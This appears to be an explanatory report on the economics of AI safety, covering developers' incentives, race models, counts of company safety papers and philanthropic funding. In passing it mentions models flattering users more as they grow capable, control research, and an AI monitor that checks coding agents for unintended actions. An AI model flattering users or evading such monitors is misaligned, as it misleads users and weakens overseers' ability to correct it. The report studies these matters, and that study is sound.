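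Customers should reward reliability more in computer code, which often fails visibly, than in medical advice, which can be wrong without the patient ever finding out. A developer knows more than its customers about what went wrong in its tests, but has little reason to publish results that make its product look worse.

Bengio and colleagues analyze incentives and do not measure how much safety work is missing. They acknowledge that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but find limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. By their argument, the case for markets holds only for harms that quickly and visibly affect the buyer, or that victims can trace to the company responsible.

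### How much of a catastrophe would a developer bear?

A developer that would lose money in a catastrophe has some incentive to prevent one, but perhaps not enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how strong that incentive must be. In their simplest case, a company with no competitors decides whether to launch a new AI system. If the system is safe, the company profits and consumers benefit. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and the company bears part of the cost.

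Suppose a safe system would be worth $1bn to the company and $4bn to consumers, and a catastrophe would do $100bn of harm. Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe, and L the company's own loss from a catastrophe in billions of dollars. The company will launch if its expected profit is greater than its expected loss:

(1 − p) × 1 > p × L

Society should want the launch if the total expected benefit is greater than the total expected harm:

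(1 − p) × 5 > p × 100

The second condition holds when the risk is below about 4.8%. Whether the company uses the same limit depends on L.

| What a catastrophe would cost the company | Highest risk at which it would launch |
|---|---|
| **$5bn** | 17% |
| **$20bn** | 4.8% |
| **$100bn** | 1.0% |

The company makes the right decision if it expects to bear $20bn, a fifth of the harm, because it also receives a fifth of the benefit. If it had to bear the whole $100bn, it would be too cautious, and consumers would sometimes go without a system worth having.

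This result helps the case for markets, because a developer's share of the harm it might do needs to match only its share of the benefit, which is its appropriability. If a developer captured 2.2% of the value, as in Nordhaus's estimate, bearing 2.2% of the harm would be enough.

A company cannot lose more than it has. A very valuable developer could bear a fifth of the losses from a $100bn accident. But if an accident killed a large part of humanity, losing the entire company would be a tiny fraction of the harm. The people who run the company also have their own lives at stake, but so does everyone else. The argument that developers share in the harm from a catastrophe is therefore most convincing for accidents that are bad enough to ruin a company but not much worse.

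### How competition can hurry a launch

Choi and colleagues then add a second company. The first company to launch gains a lasting advantage because it can learn from its users and because people find it inconvenient to switch products.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows how this can lead both companies to launch too early. A company with the market to itself earns $1bn a year from a safe system, and loses $9.5bn if it launches an unsafe one. If both launch in the first year, they split the market and any loss. Their systems are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 10% chance that they are unsafe. A year of testing would show whether they are safe. A company that launches a year before its rival keeps 75% of the market in the second year. The table gives a company's expected profit over the two years.

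| | Its rival tests for a year | Its rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests for a year** | $450m | $225m |
| **It launches now** | $625m | $425m |

Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does. But if both launch now, each expects $425m instead of the $450m it could have had if both had waited, and the risk of a catastrophe rises from zero to 10%. Testing is therefore in the companies' joint interest, but neither would pay for it alone.

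Choi and colleagues find that such a race is more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and when the companies' systems are more similar. A high valuation means that a developer has more to lose from a disaster, but also more to gain from taking the market first, which is the point Trout makes in citing these valuations.

Competition can have the opposite effect when testing reveals little. Each company may then wait for the other to launch first and learn from its rival's experience. Choi and colleagues consider this a distortion too, because early use can be the best way to find out whether a system is safe. However, they assume that a company can prevent further damage by withdrawing an unsafe system. Waiting to learn from a rival's launch doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible.

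### When everyone loses, why race?

The most extreme version of this problem concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a firm less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also slows the firm down and makes it less likely to build AGI first.

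Their first result is that when the same total resources are split between more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms continue to race. Dziuda, in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

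A simple example, separate from their model, shows the reasoning. Suppose AGI is worth $100bn to the firm that builds it, but has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $400bn. A firm that built it would expect to gain $75bn and lose $100bn, so no firm would want to build it if the others held back. Now suppose a rival will build it anyway.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Total |
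|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | $0 | $100bn | −$100bn |
| **Join, with a half chance of winning** | $37.5bn | $100bn | −$62.5bn |

The firm joins. The expected loss is the same in both rows, so it doesn't affect the decision, and wouldn't even if the catastrophe were ten times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same result from a model of when competitors choose to deploy AGI. The loss from the catastrophe appears in every competitor's calculation and cancels out. The paper also cites work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which a greater risk of extinction makes people less patient, so they invest less in reducing the risk.

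This directly answers the claim that developers will be careful because they would suffer in a catastrophe too, but the loss cancels out only if the risk is the same whether or not the firm joins. If joining raised the risk from 25% to more than a third, perhaps by forcing the rival to hurry, the firm in the example would do better to stay out. The prospect of a catastrophe deters a developer to the extent that the developer believes its own choices affect the risk. A firm may believe this more readily if it is one of three leading firms than if it is one of thirty.

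### When more money makes the race safer

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are.

| | Fewer firms than the critical number | More firms than the critical number |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value of achieving AGI, for a firm** | Positive | Negative |
| **Effect of more resources per firm on arrival** | Sooner | Sooner |
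| **Effect on the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives** | Lower | Higher |

One plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants the world to survive so it can enjoy the gain, and will spend some of any extra money on safety. A firm that expects to lose is racing mainly because the others are, and has less reason to protect an outcome that is worth little to it.

If this is right, investors' money could make a small group of leading developers safer but a crowded field more dangerous. We cannot determine from the model alone which of these describes the industry today. The model also assumes that speed and safety are separate uses of a fixed budget. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, and a developer that can use them faces an easier choice than the firms in the model.

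Racing also gives developers reasons unrelated to customers to spend on safety. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and carefully, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Safety work that rivals can see makes this promise more credible than work done in secret. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may also explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Rules that bind everyone would let their companies be careful without falling behind.

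An AI developer that fears a catastrophe benefits when a rival copies its safety method, because an accident at the rival would hurt them both. This can also reverse the usual incentive to keep research secret, which a drug company has because it loses sales when a rival copies its drug. The developer has a reason to publish methods that prevent catastrophes, even if it keeps methods that please customers to itself. However, the rival may spend the money it saves on developing AI faster.

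## What safety research do AI companies publish?

If developers favour safety work that somebody will pay for, most of their safety papers should be about making models reliable and obedient, and fewer should be about protecting outsiders or preventing catastrophes. Researchers have tested this by counting papers. The most detailed counts end in July 2024 and March 2025, and a count from 2026 partly updates them.

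### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

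A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing" removed about half of the papers. A language model then checked the rest and rejected about two thirds of them, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Using titles and abstracts, a language model put each one into a single category:

- testing and evaluation of models;
- alignment before release, which includes making models helpful as well as studying deception and power-seeking;
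- problems after release, such as addictive or manipulative products;
- ethics and bias;
- the safety of AI agents, alone or in groups;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. A company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and the number of papers on each grew quickly. The companies published few papers on policy or on problems after release throughout the period, and almost all research on ethics and bias came to be done at universities. Even the papers on testing were mostly about models in the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15 to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with products in use, with little difference between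 companies and universities.

These priorities matter beyond the companies because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

### Papers on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words related to eight high-risk subjects. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table gives their counts, and rates calculated from the totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

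| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| **Medicine** | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| **Finance** | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| **Misinformation,** including spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| **Disclosure and auditing** | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| **Behaviour:** flattery, persuasion, addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
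| **Commercial uses,** such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| **Copyright** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

As a share of their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the prediction, because customers notice a model's mistakes, while misinformation mostly hurts other people. Medicine and finance fit less well, because companies wrote about them much less than universities did, even though hospitals and banks pay for AI.

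The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, of which safety papers of all kinds made up 16%. Only about a quarter of the matching medical papers were about safety. The search could also miss relevant papers, since it found medical research through words such as "hospital" and "clinician". Each row has so few papers that a handful of missing ones could change the comparison.

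### Technical safety papers at three companies

In a narrower study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) separated work that helps customers from work that mainly prevents disasters. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, on developing AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. For each research area, they considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

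| Area | Share of papers | Main benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback:** training models on people's judgements | 39% | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| **Mechanistic interpretability:** working out how models reason internally | 24% | Recruitment, and perhaps better models later |
| **Robustness:** behaving well in unusual situations and under attack | 13% | Use where failures are costly |
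| **Safety evaluations:** testing for dangerous abilities | 11% | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| **Power-seeking:** measuring and reducing it | 4% | Little, and limits may make agents less useful |
| **Honesty** | 4% | More dependable answers |
| **Safety by design:** safer alternatives to current methods | 3% | Little in the near future |
| **Unlearning:** removing dangerous knowledge | 3% | Help with privacy law and safety rules |
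| **Model organisms:** building flawed models in order to study them | 1% | Little, and results may invite regulation |
| **Multi-agent safety:** risks when AI systems interact | 0% | Better cooperation between agents |
| **Control:** limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0% | Use of models that the company does not fully trust |

Human feedback and robustness, which both have clear commercial value, made up about half of the papers. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. The human feedback category also includes more speculative methods, such as having two copies of a model debate while a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the methods that were ready to use.

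Interpretability research is harder to explain as a way to increase sales. It accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, although few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so they may reflect that company's history and values more than any incentive the three companies share.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay neglected without outside money. They expected companies to do more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

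The three researchers searched company websites and looked for papers with certain words in the title. One of them accepted in the LessWrong discussion *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that this had missed relevant papers. (LessWrong is an online forum where many AI safety researchers post.) They also counted each paper in only one area, so small differences between areas mean little.

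### When safety scores measure general ability

Some safety research aims to improve things that would improve anyway as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this might happen by comparing safety benchmarks with tests of general ability.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores and gave each model a single capability score.

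They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| **Questions about long passages,** used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
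| **Knowledge of everyday ethics** | 82% |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions** | 81% |
| **Conversations judged for helpfulness** | 79% |
| **Equal treatment in decisions such as loans** | 33% |
| **Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards** | −28% to −43% |
| **Not flattering the user** | −67% |
| **Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks** | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 68% with each other. They call presenting gains in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing". Companies may do it to look responsible, and academics may do it to win grants. It can also happen unintentionally, when people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research.

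How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capabilities can depend on the measure used. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 20% and 96% with general capabilities. The second correlation was higher because that measure also rewards getting more answers right.

Developers already have a commercial reason to build more capable models, which will score better in the first four rows. Those rows include the usual benchmarks for human preferences and for supervising advanced AI, both of which belong to the largest area in Delaney and colleagues' count. That area's 39% share may therefore overstate how much the companies were doing for safety beyond what they would have done to improve their products. Flattery and dangerous knowledge got worse as models improved, so reducing them takes deliberate work.

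Research in the first four rows may still be useful despite the correlations. A method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and comparing different models would not reveal this. The result for dangerous knowledge is unsurprising, because a model with more general knowledge will usually have more knowledge of weapons. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

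### Newer counts

The most recent count of company papers is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute extended researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list of work that could plausibly help prevent extreme harm from misuse or misaligned AI. The list leaves out papers on hallucinations (a model's false statements), so it excludes much of the safety work that customers value most.

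| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| **OpenAI** | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| **Meta** | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Alibaba** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annual total rose from 22 papers in 2023 to 41 in 2025, and companies published another 24 in the first five months of 2026. Companies evidently publish research on catastrophic risks even though it has no customers at present. But three companies wrote 90% of the papers, and four wrote none. If buyers were paying for this research, competition should have pushed more companies into it.

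The share of a company's work that is about safety does not always rise and fall with the number of papers. Finke's LessWrong post *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to classify 378 publications by title. It found that by the end of 2025 the share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and listed more than a dozen missing posts. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on other sciences, which lowers its safety share.

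One of the missing Anthropic posts was about a model organism, so at least one company kept working in that area, as Delaney and colleagues thought in 2024 might happen. They also seem to have been right to expect growth in control research. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to check its internal coding agents for actions their users did not intend. A company that relies on agents for its own work has a direct interest in such a monitor.

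### Everyday harms or catastrophes?

Strauss and colleagues think AI companies neglect the harms their products already cause. They point to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, nearly 30 copyright cases, and invented material in court documents. None of the papers they grouped as behavioural covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. By July 2026, wrongful-death claims against AI companies had multiplied, according to the Future of Life Institute.

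Strauss and colleagues also argue that laboratory tests cannot replace research on products in use. A business that connects its software to a model may not get the safeguards in the developer's app. They found little or no published research on how many businesses add their own safeguards, or how well these work.

The Future of Life Institute's findings suggest a different gap, in preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Companies did worst in this area of the six the institute grades. The best grade was D+, and six of the nine companies failed. None had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of its systems. Reviewers doubted that even popular research areas such as interpretability would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". Catastrophic risks also produce few lawsuits or incident reports to prompt research, since the worst harms have not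 happened yet.

Part of this disagreement comes from how the studies categorize papers. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes both work that makes chatbots helpful and work on deception and power-seeking, so a large number of alignment papers could include very few about catastrophes. When Delaney and colleagues separated these subjects, power-seeking, model organisms and control together made up only 5% of the papers.

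Both sides may be right, since neither strangers harmed by misinformation nor future victims of a catastrophe pay the developer. But people harmed today can sue or complain to journalists, which may eventually give companies a reason to act. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe in advance, although the developer would suffer from it too. Which gap is more serious depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much early research would help, and counting papers doesn't measure either one.

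### Other explanations for the pattern

Profit is only one possible reason for the gaps. Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with existential risks that leads researchers to study models rather than the products built on them. Companies with similar products publish different amounts of safety research, which suggests that beliefs matter. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of all three companies they studied. That concern would explain why those companies publish research that customers do not ask for, but it would not explain why so much of that research also improves chatbots.

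Some subjects may get less research because they are harder to study. A researcher can run a benchmark in an afternoon, but might need months and many volunteers to find out whether a chatbot is addictive. The university figures support this explanation. Universities do not sell AI models, yet only 6% of their papers matched the high-risk subjects, compared with 4% at companies, and their testing research was just as concentrated in the laboratory as companies' was.

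Universities also lack data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong. They have good reasons to keep these records private. For example, a study that found harm could help somebody suing the company. If access to data is the main obstacle, more money for university research would not be enough to fill the gap.

Companies may also do research on everyday harms without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both. Anthropic has described criminals using its models for recruitment fraud and malware, but it did so in a company report, which a count of research papers can easily miss.

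Unpublished work could bias the counts in either direction. If companies keep research on product failures secret to avoid lawsuits, the counts overstate the neglect of everyday harms. But companies may also hide safety methods that make their models more capable, because rivals could copy them. The counts would then understate how much safety research serves paying customers. Research on honesty may be an example, since it made up only 4% of the papers in Delaney and colleagues' study despite its obvious commercial value. Companies may withhold robustness research because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it.

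### What the counts leave out

The totals depend heavily on how safety research is defined. ETO's *AI safety*, which compares research by country, lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's list covers nine companies and has 127 papers since 2023, all from five of those companies. A trend in one count may not appear in another.

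Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort, because a paper that takes two people a month counts the same as one that takes 50 people a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. If companies published such figures for safety and other work, outsiders could compare the resources behind each. They can't make this comparison from publications, because companies rarely publish the research that improves their leading models.

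Even complete spending figures would not show how much research society needs. The most prolific company's 46 papers on extreme risks may be far too few, while five papers on copyright may be plenty if courts can settle the main questions without more research.

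## Who pays for safety research outside the companies, and is it enough?

When no company would gain enough from a safety method to pay for developing it, donors or governments have to fund it. They face a free-rider problem too, because a foundation that wants AI to be safe benefits even when someone else pays for the research.

### Why the most concerned donor pays the most

The standard theory of voluntary giving comes from *On the private provision of public goods*, a 1986 paper by Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian. In their model, donors care about the total amount of the public good and the money they have left for other things, but not about who paid for the good. Each donor decides how much to give based on what the others are giving.

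Suppose two foundations, A and B, each have $300m a year. Each wants to maximise the product of total safety research funding and the money it has left for its other causes, so it gives until those two amounts are equal. If both give $100m, the field receives $200m and each foundation has $200m left, so neither wants to give more or less. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

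| Situation | A has | B has | A gives | B gives | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal wealth and concern** | $300m | $300m | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| **B cares half as much** | $300m | $300m | $150m | $0 | $150m |
| **An outsider gives $30m** | $300m | $300m | $90m | $90m | $210m |
| **Government taxes each $50m and spends it on safety** | $250m | $250m | $50m | $50m | $200m |
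| **$60m moves from B to A** | $360m | $240m | $160m | $40m | $200m |
| **$150m moves from B to A** | $450m | $150m | $225m | $0 | $225m |

In the second row, B is satisfied once the field has half as much money as B has left. A's $150m already buys as much safety research as B wants, so B's gift falls to zero rather than to half of what it was. A now pays alone, as one member of the group does in Olson's theory.

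One gift also displaces others. The outsider's $30m adds only $10m to the total because A and B each cut their own gifts by $10m. The government's $100m adds nothing. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete displacement among the results that surprised economists in 1986, along with the finding that moving money between donors does not change the total as long as they all keep giving. Larger transfers can raise the total by concentrating wealth in one donor, as in the last row.

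The two foundations would both prefer to give $150m each, so that the field had $300m. But if A gave $150m, B would do best to give only $75m. If B could commit to giving nothing before A decides, A would give $150m. B would keep all its money and be better off than when both give $100m, but the field would have $50m less.

Andreoni proved that, in the model, only the richest donor gives anything when the group is large, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the research that followed. Real charities have many small donors, so the model must leave something out. People may enjoy giving for its own sake, or trust their own choice of projects more than another donor's. A large gift can also attract other donors by suggesting that a project is good.

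### Who gives, and how much

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, lists the main donors to AI safety as of 1 November 2026. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
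|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $409m | $1,000m | Planned spending on catastrophic risks |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60m | $200m | A target from a recruitment page, since removed |
| **Macroscopic** | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| **Astralis Foundation** | No figure | $100m | A plan, with over $60m raised by August |
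| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35m | $64m | Grants from its main 2026 round |
| **Seven smaller funders** | $32m | $138m | A mixture of grants, plans and estimates |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide 54% in 2026. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, it will provide about two thirds. The totals count some money twice because a few of the funders give to each other. They also leave out most government spending and funders that Manifund does not profile.

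Coefficient Giving's share depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund's figure of $409m for 2025 comes from the public lists of two funds, one of which covers a wider range of catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351m for technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2025, which would make its share 69%. The post also reports $168m for 2024. Coefficient Giving expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1bn, including $352m committed in August. These figures are commitments, which recipients may spend over several years.

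Moskovitz and Tuna's own share is harder to establish. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, just over $200m of the money it directed that year, across all causes, came from donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures. Even if all of that $200m had gone to AI safety, Good Ventures would still have supplied about 37% of the field's money. Moskovitz is also providing $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, is providing $34m.

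One donor pays more than half, as the model predicts, but this is weak evidence for the model because few other people with such a large fortune had taken an interest in AI safety. The growth in giving fits the model less well. While Coefficient Giving's total more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, the total from everyone else is set to rise from $157m to $852m. If large gifts strongly displaced others, the other donors should have held back. They may have given more for the same reasons as Coefficient Giving, such as faster progress in AI, so displacement could still have reduced the increase.

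Most of this money is recent. *Announcing Trace* describes a public database that had recorded $2.8bn of AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders. Expected giving in 2026 alone equals about two thirds of that. The database's totals are approximate because Manifund, which runs it, uses AI to sort most grants by cause and makes its own estimates for funders that publish no figures.

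### What the money pays for

The largest grant Manifund lists went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory and experiments to test it. In July 2026 Resolution announced $160m from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. It will receive $108m in any case and the other $52m if it hires well and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to decide. Resolution says it aims to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the companies, which have far more capital. Few companies would pay for such work, because its results may be years away and rivals could use them for free.

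FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail under attack, has a wider range of supporters. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Together they promised more than $30m during 2025, which FAR.AI plans to use to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train new researchers and start work on policy. FAR.AI does not say how much each supporter gave, so it could still depend on one of them.

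Government programmes are much smaller. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with just over £15m. UK AISI later raised the total to £27m and announced the first 60 grants. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so not all of the £27m is public money. The Resolution grant is more than four times that total. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities about $1.5m each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Governments also employ their own safety researchers, whose salaries are not included in grant totals.

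Companies also pay for some outside research. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power worth $250m over five years. That figure is NVIDIA's own valuation of its product, and supplying it may cost the company much less.

The developers have also tried to share costs, as Olson would expect of a small group. In October 2023 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced a safety fund of more than $10m. The fund has named no new recipients since December 2025 and seems to be winding down. Companies with so much at stake could have afforded much more, though each may prefer to do safety research in-house.

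### Why comparisons with AI investment mislead

Private investment in AI is far larger than all of this. Anthropic raised about $81bn when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). That is about 44 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in the whole year.

This ratio shows that developers can outbid nonprofits for researchers and computing power, but it doesn't show that safety research has too little money. Most AI investment pays for chips, data centres and electricity, and a lot of safety research needs little of these. People also spend far more on houses than on smoke alarms, which doesn't mean they need more smoke alarms. Whether safety research needs more money depends on how much harm another dollar would prevent.

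The comparison also leaves out safety research inside the companies, which investors partly fund. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. The two amounts also cover different periods, because the figure for donors is for one year and Anthropic may take years to spend what it raised.

### The new fortunes

The AI boom has created enormous charitable wealth. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Bradley Olson of Axios (not the economist) calculates in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that those shares would be worth $100bn if the company were worth $2tn. Anthropic will own the fund, which can give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, but not to political campaigns or lobbying.

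The fund may do little for safety research outside the company. Anthropic says that its work on AI safety and interpretability will continue inside the company, and that the fund is meant for other kinds of giving. Its one example is helping people whose jobs AI affects. The fund could still make grants to independent safety researchers, but it would be a mistake to count the $100bn as safety funding.

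The personal wealth of Anthropic's seven founders may matter more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven have pledged to give away 80% of it. Anthropic also added $3 for every $1 of shares that early employees promised to charity, and about half its staff take part in a donation-matching programme.

OpenAI's charitable wealth belongs mainly to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the company's board. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130bn in October, according to Olson. The foundation also funds medical research and community groups, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of models. Manifund's estimate of $250m for 2026 is about 0.2% of the stake's value.

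Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, suggested that new giving might reach about $40bn a year in an interview for Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn of charitable assets. It also assumes that the new donors spend 10% of those assets each year. Many foundations spend more slowly, and at 5% the figure would be under $20bn.

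Most of this money will go to other causes. Americans gave $617bn to charity in 2025, according to a July article in Fortune (2026), which describes AI company employees meeting over dinner to discuss farm animals. One farm animal campaign aimed at such donors had raised $2.3m. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small share would greatly increase its funding. If 5% of Berger's $40bn went to safety research, the field would gain $2bn a year, more than the total donors expect to give it in 2026.

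### Does this wealth refute the thesis?

If donors reliably paid for whatever companies neglect, the claim that safety work with diffuse benefits goes unfunded would be wrong. Berger thinks filling this gap is a natural role for philanthropy. He told Smith that donors can pay for public goods before governments are ready to act. He also said that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving gave $36m in November 2025, clearly would not exist without such support. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years. In the invented example of the $80m safety method, the five developers together were only $20m short, and donors now make grants several times that size.

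This is good evidence that the gap is smaller than theories about profit would suggest. It is also consistent with the other half of the thesis, that research leans towards value someone can capture, because the donors are paying for work that the market left out. How much they give depends on who became rich and what they happened to care about, and nothing makes it match what society needs. If Moskovitz and Tuna had given everything to malaria prevention, safety research would have been just as necessary but could have lost well over a third of its 2025 funding.

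Donors also choose which gaps to fill. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to start new safety organisations, with up to $200m or more available for those ready to expand. According to Manifund, it automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks, so someone who wants to study whether hiring software treats applicants fairly would need another funder. Other foundations do pay for such work, but Manifund's list omits them, so it doesn't show how much public-interest alignment receives in total. The $1.85bn for AI safety does not cover every kind of work that companies neglect.

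The new money also ties safety research to the share prices of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Fortune reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of listing but were about 45% above it by 4 December. Five per cent of the company therefore rose in value from less than $75bn to about $108bn, a difference of about 18 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

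Safety researchers have already lost one large funder. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32m to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients had to return their grants.

One advantage of donors' wealth depending on AI valuations is that it may grow along with the risks if AI progresses quickly. If progress stalls, there may be less need for the research. But a serious accident might cause share prices to collapse just when researchers needed money to find out what went wrong. A crash caused by high interest rates or too many data centres would also shrink donations, even though millions of people would still be using the same models.

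Most of the money given so far does not depend on Anthropic or OpenAI shares, since the largest donors made their fortunes earlier. Some funders also try to stay independent of the industry. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in AI policy. These rules protect a funder's judgement, but its income can still drop if technology shares fall in general.

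### How much spending could be justified?

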